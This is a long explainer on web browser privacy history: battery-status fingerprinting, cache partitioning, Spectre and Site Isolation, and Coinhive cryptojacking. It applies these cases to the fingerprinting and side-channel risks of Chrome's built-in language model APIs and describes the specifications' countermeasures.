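By June 2015, Mozilla had fixed how Firefox rounded battery readings. Chrome didn't have the flaw, but its developers limited the precision of its readings anyway. The W3C's revised draft gave browsers non-binding advice to avoid precise readings, and suggested that they could also require permission, turn the feature off in private browsing, or tell users when a page had read the battery status.

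### What trackers did with it

The 2015 analysis showed what trackers could do, but not whether any did. In January 2016 Englehardt and Narayanan surveyed the million most popular websites and found two fingerprinting scripts that read the battery, on 22 sites in total. That November they and Olejnik looked more closely at the home pages of the top 50,000 sites and found code that read the battery on 841 of them.

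Most of this code came from 33 outside companies and services. Olejnik and colleagues classified 16 of them as trackers, 11 of which used the battery as part of a fingerprint. Eight had uses the designers would have recognised, such as measuring how well embedded videos played. The team couldn't classify the other nine, in some cases because the code was deliberately hard to read. One of the trackers, Augur, advertised "cookieless tracking" and combined the charge level with the device's fonts, screen, processor and other properties.

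The trackers' scripts appeared on 347 sites, about 0.7% of the sample, so battery tracking was uncommon. But those sites made up about 48% of the sites where the team could tell what the feature was for. Such a small loss of privacy might have been acceptable if many sites had also used the feature to save power, but hardly any did.

In May 2016, Uber disclosed that customers with nearly empty phone batteries were more willing to pay the higher prices it charges at busy times. This raised another worry, that companies would start charging such customers more. Olejnik and colleagues report this fear but give no example of a company doing it. Mozilla's developers took it into account when they discussed the feature's future.

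### How each browser responded

Mozilla removed the battery feature in Firefox 52, released in March 2017, and since then only the browser's own code has been able to read the battery. In the mailing-list discussion, Kruitbosch supported removal and could think of no real reason for a site like the image host imgur.com to use information about a visitor's battery (Kruitbosch and Kew, 2016). Olejnik and colleagues found no earlier case of a browser removing an entire interface over privacy.

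WebKit contained code for the Battery Status API. In *Remove Battery Status API from the tree*, Eidson (2016), an Apple engineer, proposed deleting it because of the tracking risk, and added that the developers of WebKit's Linux version saw no reason to keep it. The deletion did not affect Safari users because Apple had never turned the feature on in Safari.

Yandex Browser, which uses Chrome's engine, kept the battery interface but reported a full battery to every site unless the user chose to share the real level. Sites that used the interface still received a value, but they couldn't use it to distinguish between users who hadn't shared their real level.

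Chrome still lets sites read real battery values, and its developers have found the feature hard to restrict. Roguski (2020), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, proposed putting it under what is now called Permissions Policy, so that an embedded frame from another origin could read the battery only if the outer page allowed it. Chromium's counters showed such frames reading the battery on about 3.1% of page loads. Several of the people who approve changes to Chromium liked the proposal but wanted evidence that it wouldn't break legitimate sites. Roguski searched through 10,000 results from an archive of web pages and found advertising firms, analytics services and YouTube's video player. Roguski guessed that most of them were fingerprinting or checking the type of device, but couldn't be sure because the code was too obscure.

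Two years later nobody had finished that work, but Chrome did make a smaller change in 2022. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Kubo Da Costa, 2022) proposed limiting the feature to secure contexts, and Chrome 103 introduced the restriction. According to Chromium's counter, insecure pages read the battery on about 0.3% of page loads, mostly through embedded YouTube videos, trackers and performance monitoring. The restriction probably does little against fingerprinting, since a tracker can serve its script over HTTPS. Can I use's *Battery Status API*, a table of browser support, still lists the feature as available in Chrome and Edge.

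The ambient light sensor, which lets a page read how bright the surroundings are, had a similar precision problem. This time reviewers tested the browsers and read their source code while the W3C was still working on the specification. They found a rounding problem in the light readings, which Chrome and Firefox both fixed. Someone reading only the specification could easily have missed it, just as the battery draft gave readers no reason to suspect a problem in Firefox on Linux.

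### One stored copy for every site

Battery Status gave pages a fact directly, but browsers have also revealed facts indirectly through their cache, the copies they keep of files such as fonts and scripts. For many years all sites shared the same cache. If a newspaper and a shop used the same font from the same server, the shop's site loaded slightly faster for someone who had already read the newspaper. Pages could measure this difference. If a file used by another site arrived almost instantly, the visitor had probably been to that site, so the shared cache revealed parts of people's browsing history.

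Browsers stopped this by partitioning the cache, keeping a separate set of copies for each site the visitor opens. Safari began doing this in 2013, Chrome in 2020 and Firefox in 2021. The browser now has to download the font again for the shop, even if the newspaper's copy is on the disk. Google measured the effect in Chrome and found that about 4% more data was fetched over the network and pages took about 0.3% longer to first show any content, differences few people would notice.

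A built-in model is also a file that sites share, and a site can learn something about what has happened on the computer before from whether the model is present. The simplest solution would again be a separate copy for each site. But the model takes up about 4.27 GB, according to TrendAI, so ten sites would need nearly 43 GB. Bogadi's main argument for the Prompt API was that sharing one model saves bandwidth and disk space, and separate copies would lose those savings.

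The draft specification of the Writing Assistance APIs, from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, discusses storing a separate copy of the model for each site, and two variants that use fewer resources. In the first, the browser stores a single copy but downloads the model again whenever a new site asks for it, which saves disk space but not time or bandwidth. In the second, the browser simulates the download by making the new site wait about as long as the real one took, so the user loses only time. However, a page might detect the simulation because its other network traffic doesn't slow down. The site that triggered the real download could also try to prolong it, to send a signal to other sites through the length of their wait.

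A cached font that only one newspaper uses is evidence of a visit to that newspaper, whereas a downloaded model shows only that some site, or Chrome itself, once fetched it. As more computers acquire the model, sites will be able to infer less from its presence about what the owners have done and more about their hardware. The Translator is more like the cached font, because it may need a separate download for each pair of languages. A site that finds a pack for a minority language already installed may have learned something personal about the visitor.

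### How much the download status reveals

Battery Status was one of the cases behind the W3C's current advice on fingerprinting, *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications*, which encourages designers to minimize new identifying information and document what remains. The Writing Assistance draft does this much more thoroughly than the battery draft did. Denicola (2025) told the TAG in March 2025 that the draft's full privacy section was almost ready. Google also relies on that section for the Prompt API, which it opened to all websites more than a year later.

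The section measures the risk in bits. One bit is enough to divide devices into two equal groups, two bits into four, and so on, and about 30 bits would be enough to tell a billion devices apart. The draft considers two cases:

- **One model for everything.** If the browser uses a single model for summarising, writing and rewriting, a page can learn which of the four availability states it is in. Four states give log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
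- **Separate downloads for each setting.** The Summarizer offers 4 types of summary, 2 formats and 3 lengths. With 4 possible states, that makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 combinations, and log₂ 96 is about 6.6 bits.

The second figure assumes that the browser downloads an extra component, called a fine-tuning, for each of the Summarizer's settings. A browser that used one model for all of them and changed only its instructions would reveal just two bits. The calculation also counts only one combination of settings in one state. If all 24 combinations had their own downloads, and their states varied independently, the maximum would be 24 × 2 = 48 bits. Real devices would reveal far less, because most people would never have triggered most of the downloads. The two-bit figure is also a maximum, because it assumes that all four states are equally common, and a computer is "downloading" only briefly.

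On these figures, a browser with a single model adds little to a fingerprint. A battery reading rounded to two digits would also have added little by itself, but trackers collected those readings because they could combine them with other data.

### Rules for downloads

The draft's first protection is download masking, in which the browser answers "downloadable" even when the model is already on the device. This resembles Yandex's practice of reporting a full battery. The draft suggests that browsers mask by default and remember, separately for each site, interface and set of options, whether to stop masking. A site would start getting true answers after it had called create() and either started a download or obtained a session.

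Masking leaves the answer "unavailable" unchanged, so a page can still learn whether the computer can run the model. In Chrome, that depends on disk space, memory and the graphics processor. A site has a good reason to check, since it shouldn't offer a button that can't work, but it also learns a small fact about the hardware.

The second protection is that create() has checks, such as requiring user interaction before a download, which make it less convenient for trackers than availability(). A tracker that starts a download also changes the status it was trying to measure, from "downloadable" to "downloading" to "available", and the status normally never goes back. The checks protect computers without the model better, because create() needs no interaction once the model is available.

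These protections would fail if a page could reset the status, so a browser should keep a download that the page has abandoned, even by sending the visitor to another site. Users can still cancel downloads. Progress reports also hide earlier downloading. If one tab has already fetched 90% of the model, a page in a second tab receives progress from 0 to 100% for the remaining 10%, so it can't detect that another site started first.

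Pages shouldn't be able to make the browser delete models either. In the draft's example, a browser offers 100 language pairs for translation but keeps only the 30 most recently used. A page could push out old pairs by requesting new ones, which would change the old pairs' status back to "downloadable". The draft recommends refusing new downloads when space runs short. This could annoy someone who wants a new language and hasn't used the old ones for months, so the draft also suggests letting users manage the stored models.

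For sensitive languages, browsers may simulate a download that isn't needed. If a site asks for a translator from English to a minority language and waits two or three seconds, it can't easily tell whether the language pack was already on the computer or downloaded quickly. The draft calls this plausible deniability but says a determined site might still detect the simulated download.

### Model versions

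The model's version can also help identify a device. The interfaces report neither the version nor the exact size of the download, but versions behave differently, so a site may be able to infer the version by comparing the model's replies with known patterns. The draft acknowledges that hiding the version number doesn't prevent this.

The most effective remedy is to tie the model's version to the browser's. Pages can already detect the browser's version, so if every copy of that version used the same model, identifying the model would reveal nothing more. Under the draft, browsers should limit how many model versions can go with each browser version. Browsers that use a model supplied by the operating system may not be able to comply, because they don't control its updates.

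A strict link between the browser version and the model version could also make the old model unusable after each browser update, and the model's status would return to "downloadable" until the new one arrived. To avoid this, the draft lets a browser keep using the old model while it downloads the replacement. For that short time, a site that made the effort could recognise the small group of people with a new browser and an old model.

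### What browsers must do and what Chrome does

Most of the privacy rules in the draft use "should", which in a specification lets a browser maker depart from a rule for good reason. A "must" would bind every conforming browser. The draft explains that browsers might protect users in completely different ways, for instance by storing separate copies of small models.

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
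| Check the Permissions Policy, and require user interaction before a download | Must |
| Base progress reports only on the data that remains | Must |
| Reset masking when the user clears a site's other data | Must, if the browser masks site by site |
| Disguise the download status | Should, where privacy requires it |
| Keep a download when a page cancels or the visitor leaves | Should |
| Stop pages from causing the deletion of models | Should |
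| Limit the number of model versions for each browser version | Should |
| Simulate downloads to hide sensitive languages | May |

Chrome checks the Permissions Policy and requires interaction before it downloads the model. Google described some of Chrome's other protections, mainly for translation and speech recognition, in W3C TAG's review of its plan to let websites recognise speech on the user's own device (*On-device Web Speech API*, 2025). Google said that when a page cancels a request to the Translator, Chrome stops reporting progress but doesn't cancel the download. For speech, Google promised the same protections against fingerprinting as for translation, and said Chrome would have only one language pack per language at a time and would delete the packs when the user cleared the browser's storage.

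Google described the details in a document that most of the TAG's members couldn't open. When one of them pointed this out, Google replied that it couldn't share the contents and referred them to the draft's public privacy section. That section lists the options a browser has, but not which ones Chrome has chosen. Outsiders would have to test the browser or read Chromium's source code to find out which, as the reviewers of the light sensor did. Google's assurances about the Translator also don't establish that Chrome treats Gemini Nano the same way.

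In the speech review, the TAG questioned whether sites needed to check availability without showing the user anything. It suggested that sites request all the languages they need in a single permission prompt, which would give trackers less opportunity to probe in secret. Google answered that sites have to know whether a feature, such as a "Transcribe Locally" button, can work before they display it. The TAG's members largely accepted this. They had also warned that sites could probably detect a language pack's exact version, and proposed allowing only one version for each major version of the browser. This is stricter than the Writing Assistance draft, which limits the number of versions but not to one.

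The TAG raised a different concern about the Prompt API in August 2025, in a review that it withdrew a day later. It argued that prompts can contain sensitive data or preferences and could therefore become a new means of tracking. Denicola replied for Google: "This is false. Prompt content is not retained." The reply is reasonable on this point. The page that writes a prompt already knows what is in it, and if the browser stores nothing, another site can't retrieve it later (leaks while the model is running are a separate problem). But the exchange didn't cover the fingerprinting risks that the draft identifies, which come from the model's availability and version, not the content of prompts.

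## How are websites kept apart on shared hardware, and does that work for a shared model?

A browser that deletes every prompt can still leak information while the model is running, because several websites may be using the same hardware. In these leaks, called side channels, information escapes through timing or shared hardware rather than through a feature's intended output. Side channels became an urgent problem for browser makers in January 2018, when Google's security team Project Zero disclosed the processor attacks known as Spectre and Meltdown.

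### What Spectre changed

An operating system runs programs as processes, each with its own memory that other processes normally can't read. Inside a process, only the program's own checks keep data apart. In early 2018 Chrome already used many processes, but a page typically shared its process with the cross-origin iframes it contained and the pop-up windows it opened. Within a shared process, Chrome relied on its own checks to stop one site from reading another's data.

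Spectre made those checks unreliable. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Code that measures time precisely may be able to use these traces to work out the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. According to Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018), an untrustworthy page might therefore be able to read anything in its own process, including another site's cookies and passwords.

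Spectre also exposed embedded files. A page has always been able to display a photograph from another site without being allowed to read its pixels. Google's *Why you need "cross-origin isolated" for powerful features* (2020) explains that this protection fails against Spectre because the browser has to load the pixels into the page's process to display them.

Browser makers couldn't fix this like an ordinary bug. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) points out that the attacks rely on processors working ahead, not on a mistake in the browser. Working ahead makes computers much faster, and manufacturers are unlikely to give it up.

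### Less precise clocks

The quickest response was to make time harder to measure. On 3 January 2018, Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) reported that its own experiments had confirmed the danger for web pages. A new version of Firefox, released the next day, reduced the precision of the clock that pages can read to 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) and switched off a feature called SharedArrayBuffer.

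SharedArrayBuffer lets a page and its background workers share memory without copying it, which speeds up demanding programs. A page can also use it to build a very precise clock. Chrome, too, switched the feature off, only six months after introducing it.

Mozilla called these measures partial and short-term, and Reis and colleagues later judged the whole approach ineffective. Browser makers are unlikely to find all of the many ways to build a clock in a browser. Attackers can also amplify the timing differences they are measuring until a coarse clock can detect them. The restrictions also hurt legitimate software such as AutoCAD, a design program that relied on SharedArrayBuffer.

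Browser makers also changed how they compile JavaScript, the language of web pages, so that the processor would be less likely to access forbidden data while guessing. The changes slowed some programs by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding new variants of the attack. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that a complete defence through compilation was impractical.

### A process for each site

Chrome's long-term solution was to assume that a page could read all the memory in its process, and to keep other sites' data out of that process. Google had already been working on this design, called Site Isolation, for several years because of a different threat, bugs that let an attacker take control of a process. In July 2018 it announced that Chrome 67 had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of desktop users. With it, the advertisement from ads.example runs in a different process from the recipe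 page that contains it, and the operating system keeps the two apart.

A "site" here means the scheme and the registered domain, which is broader than an origin, so recipes.example and shop.recipes.example can still share a process. Reis and colleagues chose this unit because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that relaxes the boundary between related subdomains, and stricter separation would have broken some of those pages.

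Separate processes don't protect a site's data if another site's page can load that data into its own process. A page could, for example, request a file of account balances as if it were an image. The file would fail to display, but the balances would already be in the process's memory. Chrome tries to recognise such files and withhold them before they reach the process. This filter blocks fewer than 1% of responses and rarely affects how pages work.

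All these extra processes need memory. Reis and colleagues compared Chrome users on Windows with and without Site Isolation over two weeks in October 2018:

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Page processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Page processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

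Memory use rose by 9–13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process had less to do. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start showing content. Going back or forward to a page slowed more, with the 25th-percentile delay growing from 177 to 227 milliseconds. The Chrome team accepted the extra memory use and delays because the attacks were severe.

Site Isolation doesn't stop every leak. It relies on the operating system and the processor to protect one process from another, and some attacks of the same family cross that boundary. Even without such an attack, a page could sometimes learn something about a frame in another process from the timing of events, such as when the frame finished loading. The Chrome team received reports of five bugs of this kind after the launch, and another 14 that exposed images or media from other sites, which Site Isolation doesn't protect.

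### Extra power for isolated pages

Once Site Isolation was in place, Google brought SharedArrayBuffer back in Chrome 68, but only on desktop computers, because the additional processes were too demanding for phones. According to Google's *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92*, the solution also had a gap, because Chrome withheld only files in the wrong format for the request, and a genuine image or script can contain private information too.

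Browser makers then agreed on cross-origin isolation. Under it, a page can use SharedArrayBuffer and more precise clocks if it gives up the ability to load other origins' content without their consent. Firefox introduced this in July 2020. Chrome followed with version 88 on Android and extended the requirement to desktop in version 92.

To become isolated, a page sends two headers, which are instructions that accompany it from the server:

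- **Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy**, set to "require-corp", blocks files from other origins unless those origins have agreed. If recipes.example displays photographs from photos.example, they disappear until photos.example marks them as available to other sites.
- **Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy**, set to "same-origin", cuts the connection between the page and windows from other origins. A shop that opens a payment provider's pop-up can then no longer communicate with it directly.

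Both requirements can break a working website, and the owner often can't repair it alone because an advertising company or payment provider may have to change its own servers first. W3C TAG's *Document-Isolation-Policy* (2024), which proposes an easier method, reports that SharedArrayBuffer can improve computation time by about 40%, but that both headers "have proven hard to deploy".

Google itself had trouble making the change. It gave desktop sites a temporary exemption that was due to last until at least Chrome 113. In October 2025, Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* (2025) requested a sixth extension, to Chrome 146, because Google Earth still wasn't finished. In April 2026, a developer named Mermer asked in the same discussion whether there would be another extension, since about a fifth of their company's clients weren't ready.

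Few sites have opted into this isolation. HTTP Archive, a project that surveys millions of web pages, found the embedder header on nearly 0.75% of sites in 2025. More than 80% of those had set it to "unsafe-none", which restricts nothing, so fewer than two sites in a thousand were using a value that could isolate them. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found the header on 54,459 of 819,002 popular sites, or 6.6%. That survey covered a different set of sites and counted the header whatever its value, so it doesn't show that isolation has become common.

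The easier method, described in *Document Isolation Policy* (Lamy, 2025), may help. It uses a single header, available from Chrome 137, to isolate one page or frame at a time. The page can still embed ordinary frames and communicate with pop-ups. It can also load images from other sites without those sites' permission if the browser requests them without the visitor's cookies, since the browser then receives the public version, which contains less to steal.

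### One model for many pages

Site Isolation works because a browser can give each site its own process without using too much memory. A language model is too big to load separately for each site. In the 2018 measurements, the median user had six different sites open. If all six used the built-in model, and each loaded copy took as much memory as TrendAI's figure of 4.27 GB for the model on disk, the copies would need almost 26 GB, while Chrome accepts computers with 16 GB.

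According to the Web Machine Learning Community Group, browsers therefore commonly load the model once and share it between pages. Each page still has its own sessions. A page can copy one of its own sessions with clone(), but the draft Prompt API specification gives it no command for opening another site's session.

What the sites share depends partly on the browser, because the draft leaves queues and caches to browser makers. In general, the division looks like this:

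| Part | Used by | What another site might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and system prompt | One session | Nothing, if the browser separates sessions correctly |
| Record of how much of the length limit is used | One session | Nothing, on the same condition |
| Weights, the learned numbers that determine the replies | Every site | The model's version |
| Graphics memory and processing time | Every site and other programs | That something is keeping the hardware busy |
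| Request queue, if there is one | Every site | That something else is using the model, and roughly for how long |
| Saved work from earlier prompts, if sessions share it | Possibly every site | That someone recently submitted similar text |

The weights are the largest part of a shared model and the safest to share, because they are the same for everyone and a prompt doesn't change them. The risk comes from the much smaller amount of data that the browser creates while answering a prompt, and from how long the answer takes.

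A queue could leak information through delays. If a page's short request takes unusually long, the site's operator may infer that something else is using the model. The delay alone reveals little, since the cause might be any site or one of Chrome's own features. It would reveal more to an operator who already suspected what the visitor was doing. Giving background pages lower priority is fair to the visitor but could make this inference easier, because a background page would then wait longest when the visitor was using the model elsewhere.

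Sharing saved computation between sites could leak more. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the software running it can save the intermediate results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same words, so that the next answer starts sooner. If sessions from different sites shared these results, one site might be able to infer from a fast answer that another had recently sent the same opening.

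Coarser clocks would help even less here than they did against Spectre. A language model typically takes milliseconds or longer to produce each word, so a page could notice many delays with a clock a thousand times less precise than a Spectre attack needs. Cross-origin isolation wouldn't help either, because it controls what enters a page's own process, and these leaks would come from a model outside that process. Isolation also gives the page a more precise clock. The Prompt API doesn't require isolation, and these leaks are little reason to change that.

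Partitioning is more promising. Browsers now keep separate copies of cached files for each site, and they could do the same with saved work from prompts, or delete that work when a session ends. The model would have to repeat some calculations, but the browser wouldn't need a second copy of the weights. A page could still tell from its wait in the queue that the model was busy. To prevent that, a browser would have to add delays or limit how often pages can send requests, and users would notice long delays.

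### What Chromium tells its own developers

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* set two main goals: to prevent attackers from running their own code and to prevent user information from passing between origins. Keeping the weights secret isn't a goal, because anyone can inspect a model on their own computer.

For the first goal, the guidelines treat a model as ordinary risky software. Programs that run models are usually written in languages that don't protect against memory errors, and an attacker may be able to exploit such an error with a malformed file. A model that processes complex data from an untrusted source must therefore run in a sandbox, a process with very few privileges, unless Chrome first converts the image or recording to a safe format in a separate sandboxed process. Plain text that the software only splits into tokens, the short pieces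 of text a model works with, doesn't count as complex. The distinction matters for the Prompt API because pages can send it images and audio as well as text. The guidelines also recommend checking the size and format of inputs, limiting the length of outputs, and testing the interfaces with many malformed inputs.

A sandbox protects the rest of the computer from a compromised model, but it doesn't keep two sites apart if the same sandboxed model handles both their prompts. To keep the sites apart, the guidelines require "appropriate sessionization", meaning that each use of the model gets its own session. They also warn that there are likely to be side channels that "could leak some information about previous inputs".

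Chromium's warning is a prediction about large models in general, and it doesn't cite a case in which one website learned another's prompts from Gemini Nano. The only remedy it gives developers is sessions. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft has rules on shared hardware to stop one page from slowing down another, but they don't cover what a page might learn from the slowdown. The warning still deserves weight because it comes from the project that builds the browser, and because the bugs found after Site Isolation show that timing can reveal information even across separate processes.

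Downloading a shared model can also create a channel that leaks information between sites. Cáceres (2025), writing for the TAG that November, worried that two sites could identify the same user by watching the progress of a download. The draft already limits this by reporting progress only on the data that remains. Cáceres suggested going further by having the browser ask about the download and show its progress in its own window, so that pages would get no information about it. This would remove the channel instead of making it noisier. The TAG's members couldn't agree on an overall verdict on the Prompt API.

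### What the model may remember

The draft bans training a model on user input or storing that input where a model can consult it later. This also covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored documents and adds them to the prompt. A browser using this technique could carry a visitor's words from one site to another without changing the model's weights.

Chromium's guidelines are a little looser, because they also cover Chrome's own features. They allow for models trained on data from the device, but require developers to treat the weights as sensitive, since they may contain information about the user. Under the draft, websites couldn't use such a model if its training data included what users had entered.

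It is less clear whether the ban covers saved work from earlier prompts. This work comes from user input and the model uses it later, so a strict reading would forbid sharing it between sites. But the draft's example and reasons concern what the model might reveal in its replies, and saved work normally changes only how quickly a reply arrives. An explicit rule against sharing saved work between sites would remove the ambiguity.

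The W3C TAG discussed a related question in August 2025, according to its minutes. One participant, Martin, thought that users might want the browser to keep a log of prompts, perhaps to see which resources a site had used, so a complete ban on saving them would go too far outside private browsing. Another, Jeffrey, replied that what mattered was whether saving them affected the model's later behaviour in ways that harmed privacy. The draft's wording is compatible with this, since it would allow a log that only the user can read. Such a log would also let users see which prompts a site had sent.

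### Models supplied by the operating system

A browser that uses the operating system's model instead of its own saves disk space and gives the user similar results across programs. But the draft warns that the browser remains responsible for privacy and security despite having less control over the model. It draws particular attention to the rules on user input and shared hardware.

Operating systems mostly distinguish between programs, while browsers distinguish between origins. To the operating system, a request from a bank's page and one from recipes.example may both look like requests from Chrome. If the system kept one history for each program, text from the bank could influence a reply to the recipe site.

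In May 2025, Martin, a TAG member, told the group that, as he understood it, Chrome would not use the platform's model, partly to avoid leaks between origins. He said the platform's interface might take inputs into "a common context that is not origin-aware". This is his account of Chrome's thinking, not a statement from Google, and the leak he described was a possibility that no one had observed. DanA, who had raised the question of such leaks, replied that it depended on which threats one had in mind.

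That August, another participant, Marcos, reported that text from an input field that used Apple Intelligence, the AI features in Apple's operating systems, had shown up in the user's ChatGPT history. Jeffrey thought this sounded like a bug, while Martin suggested that some users might want it. Marcos then asked what would happen in private browsing. A browser can delete its own records when a private window closes, but not a copy that an outside service has saved to the user's account.

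## What happened when websites could use visitors' computing power?

A site can profit from using its visitors' computers to do its work, even if it learns nothing about the visitors. Starting in late 2017, thousands of sites used visitors' browsers to mine cryptocurrency, usually without asking. The TAG had this episode in mind when it reviewed the Prompt API in 2025.

### What Coinhive offered

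Mining is how some cryptocurrencies confirm payments and create new coins. Computers compete to find a suitable number, which they can only do by guessing. They combine each guess with recent payments and put it through a fixed calculation, whose result is called a hash. The first computer to get a small enough hash earns new coins. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that ordinary computers can't compete with. Monero's designers chose a calculation that depends on fast access to about 2 MB of memory. Ordinary processors do this well, so visitors' laptops were worth using for mining it.

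A single laptop would almost never win. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth et al., 2018) reports that about one guess in 55 billion succeeded in spring 2018. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch et al., 2018) assumes that an average computer made 80 guesses a second. At that rate, making 55 billion guesses would have taken about 22 years. Coinhive, a service launched in September 2017, pooled the guesses of visitors to many sites. Site owners added its script to their pages, and Coinhive paid them for the guesses and kept 30% of the proceeds.

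Coinhive first pitched mining in visitors' browsers as an alternative to advertising, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). It also ran a link shortener that made people mine before it sent them to their destination. Rüth and colleagues found 1.7 million of these links in February 2018, and ten accounts had created about 85% of them. Hundreds of the links required so many guesses that a laptop would have needed several billion years to finish, perhaps because their creators had misunderstood the setting.

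The script used features that browsers offered to every page without a permission prompt. WebAssembly made the calculation fast, web workers spread it over several processor cores, and WebSockets delivered new puzzles over a connection to a server that stayed open. Coinhive had a version that asked visitors first, but Rüth and colleagues found it on far fewer sites than the ordinary one.

Attackers also put miners on sites they didn't own. *Truth in Web Mining* (Papadopoulos, Ilia and Markatos, 2018) describes how attackers compromised Browsealoud, a screen-reading tool that many sites embed, and spread a miner to more than 4,000 websites. One belonged to the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

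### How many sites were mining

Researchers' estimates of the number of mining sites varied widely, mainly because they counted different things. The quickest method was to search the source code of web pages for the names of known mining scripts. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) used this method and found Coinhive's script on 30,611 sites in December 2017.

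Musch and colleagues visited the front pages of the million most popular sites in an automated copy of Chrome and picked out 4,627 that used a lot of processor time or features typical of cryptocurrency miners. They then watched each page for 30 seconds without interacting with it. On 1,939 sites, a single function kept using at least 10% of the processor, which they took as a sign of mining. Another 567 sites contained the same mining code but weren't running it at the time.

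| Study | Sample | Method | Mining sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 3 million front pages | Search for 3,610 blocklist entries | 107,511 (3.6%) |
| Rüth and colleagues | 138 million domains | Match front pages against a blocklist | Under 0.08% |
| Rüth and colleagues | Million most popular sites | Run pages and recognise known mining code | 737 (about 0.07%) |
| Musch and colleagues | Million most popular sites | Measure processor use, then search for the same code | 2,506 (0.25%) |

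The 3.6% figure is probably much too high, because a text search also finds scripts that never run, and blocklists contain mistakes. When Rüth and colleagues checked 993 popular sites that a blocklist had flagged, only 129 contained mining code in WebAssembly. One entry on the list matched an advertising network for games.

The two studies that ran the pages are more reliable. They suggest that between one in 1,400 and one in 400 popular sites had a miner in 2018. Both studies could have missed sites that mined only on inner pages, such as a video player page. Musch and colleagues may also have counted a few badly written pages that kept the processor busy needlessly, although almost all the WebAssembly code they collected closely resembled Coinhive's.

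### What mining earned and what it cost

To estimate Coinhive's income, Rüth and colleagues requested the current puzzle from its servers every half-second for four weeks and matched the puzzles to blocks, the batches of payments that Monero's miners complete. Visitors to sites using Coinhive had mined 1.18% of all blocks. The blocks were worth about $150,000 a month at the exchange rate of the time, before Coinhive paid site owners their 70%.

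Individual sites made little money. Musch and colleagues estimated that sites made an average of $5.80 a day from 24,721 visitors, or about one cent for every 43 visitors. The most profitable site, which offered free films, could have made $340 a day.

Advertising usually paid better. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the two for a site with 100,000 one-minute visits a month:

- **Mining:** If every visitor had a powerful computer that made 300 guesses a second, the site would collect 1.8 billion guesses. Coinhive paid 0.0001468 Monero per million, so the site would earn 0.264 Monero, or about $54.
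- **Advertising:** Three advertisements per visit, at $1 per thousand views, would earn $300, about 5.5 times as much.

Mining overtook advertising only if visitors stayed for more than 5.3 minutes, which helps explain why free film sites liked it.

Visitors supplied the processing power and paid for the electricity. In the same study, mining sites used the visitor's processor 59 times as much as sites with advertisements did, and made the computer draw twice as much power. An attacker who put a miner on someone else's site paid for neither the site nor the electricity, so even a few dollars a day was profit.

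### Why mining declined

Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019. In a closing statement quoted by The Hacker News (2019), it said browser mining was no longer "economically viable". Monero's price had fallen by more than 85% in a year. The number of guesses per second had dropped by more than half after a change to Monero's rules, and another change was due the day after the closure.

Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, returned to 2,770 sites that an earlier study had caught mining. Only 24 still were. The team also inspected 500 of the sites by hand:

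| State of the site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| No longer running a mining script | 344 |
| Offline | 92 |
| Still trying to load Coinhive's script | 58 |
| Running another miner | 6 |

The 58 sites that still tried to load Coinhive's script are good evidence that Coinhive's closure mattered, since the code was still in place and failed only because Coinhive's servers were gone. But revisiting old sites can't reveal new ones. When the team searched for the scripts that the 24 surviving sites used, it found them on 632 sites.

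Chrome's defences had less to do with the decline. Chrome limited background tabs six months before Coinhive launched, but exempted pages with open WebSocket connections, which miners typically used. It began removing heavy advertisements only after Coinhive had closed. Browser makers also banned mining add-ons, which people install themselves, but these bans didn't cover scripts in web pages. The Hacker News' *3500 websites hijacked to secretly mine* (2025) connects the bans with Coinhive's end, though Coinhive itself gave economic reasons. Varlioglu and colleagues add that advertising networks had begun to check for miners more strictly.

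Mining declined mostly because profits fell, so it could return wherever it was profitable. In July 2025 the security company c/side found a hidden miner on more than 3,500 compromised sites. The miner ran in web workers, adjusted its workload to the device, and still received its tasks through WebSockets.

### Limits on processor time and data

Pages use timers to schedule work, and Chrome had long limited timers in background tabs to running once a second. Background tabs still accounted for a third of Chrome's power use on desktop computers. Starting with Chrome 57 in March 2017, if a background tab used too much processor time, the browser delayed its timers until the tab's average use fell to 1% of one core. The Chromium Blog announced exemptions for tabs that were playing audio or had a real-time connection, since a chat or a call has to keep working while the user reads something else.

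After Coinhive appeared, a Chrome developer suggested limiting processor use by visible pages too. Under the proposal, quoted in HotHardware's *Google Mulls Chrome Feature To Block Embedded Browser Cryptocurrency Miners*, a page that used, say, 100% of the processor for 60 seconds would enter a "battery saver mode", in which Chrome would slow it down, tell the user and let them lift the restriction. The developer described this as a permission with an unusual trigger, because the page would never request it. Musch and colleagues proposed a similar limit, an allowance of processor minutes for each tab. Both ideas would have dealt with the problem Mozilla noted in 2018, that users can't easily tell which site is using the processor heavily.

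In 2020 Google introduced a stricter limit for advertisements. Chrome removes an advertisement that the user hasn't clicked or tapped if it does any of the following:

- uses more than 4 MB of data
- uses more than 15 seconds of processor time within any 30 seconds
- uses more than 60 seconds of processor time in total

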